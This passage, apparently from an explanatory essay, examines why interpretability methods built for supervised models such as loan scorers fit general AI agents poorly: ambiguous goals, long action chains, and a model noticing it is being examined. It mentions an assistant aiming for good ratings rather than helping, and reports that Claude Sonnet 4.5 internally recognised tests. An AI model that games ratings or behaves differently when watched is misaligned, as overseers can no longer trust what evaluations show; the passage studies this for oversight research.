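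The comparison is weakest where a general system does something that a supervised model never does, such as pursue goals. A loan model returns a score, and nobody needs to ask what it is trying to achieve. But the same action by an agent can serve different goals. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained on colour, shape and texture all earned the same rewards, and their preferences became visible only in rooms where those features were separated. The researchers could build such rooms because they had designed the ambiguity. An AI that helps a user might be aiming to help or to get a good rating, and an attribution for one helpful act could look the same in both cases.

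Long sequences of actions are another difficulty. *Transparency and AGI safety* describes supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which each action earns a fixed reward or nothing, and the system then moves to a random new situation. A loan model's decision about one applicant doesn't determine who applies next, whereas an agent's actions change what it sees later. Suppose an agent reads an email at step 3 and refunds a customer at step 40. To find out whether the email mattered, an analyst could delete it and keep steps 4 to 39 as they were, but some of those steps may be replies to the deleted email. If the analyst instead reruns the agent from step 3 without the email, the agent may never reach the refund decision. The DeepMind team reports that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long chains of reasoning.

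Finally, a general system may detect that it is being examined. A loan model gives the same score for the same numbers, whoever submits them. A dishonest developer can build one that hides discrimination from explanation software, but nobody built Claude Sonnet 4.5 to behave differently in tests. Its internals did contain a usable sign that it had recognised the test, though nobody can yet check whether that will be true of more capable models.
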